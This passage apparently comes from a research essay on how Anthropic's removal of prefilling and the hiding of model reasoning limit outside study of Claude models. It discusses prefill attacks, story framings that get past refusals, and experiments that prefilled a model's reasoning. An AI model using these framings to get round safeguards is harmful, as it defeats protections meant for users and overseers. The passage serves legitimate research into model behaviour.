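Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Prefilling can also return an error on Haiku 5.5, according to the entry for 7 October. Some older models still accept it, but Anthropic is retiring them. It scheduled Opus 4, whose reasoning Marks and colleagues prefilled in the paperclip experiment, for June 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November.

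This change prevents one attack but does nothing against stories, which don't need prefilling. It matters more for research, because outsiders can't make a current Claude model start its answers to a plain request and to a story with the same words. They can ask for those words in the prompt, as Wei and colleagues did, but that changes the request, and the model may not comply.

The reasoning is also hard to study from outside. On Opus 5.5, users can't switch it off, the interface leaves out its text by default, and the system may decline requests that push the model to repeat it. For accounts opened since 31 August 2026, the interface by default returns an error if someone changes an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it. A researcher with such an account therefore can't simply move the reasoning from a plain request to a story request to test whether the request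 or the reasoning controls the answer.

Even where prefilling is available, a bracketed role name such as "[Sherlock Holmes]", which Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends, sets both the first words and the speaker, so it can't show which one matters. Researchers can use better-matched openings with open models, but only Anthropic can run the full crossed experiment on current Claude models.
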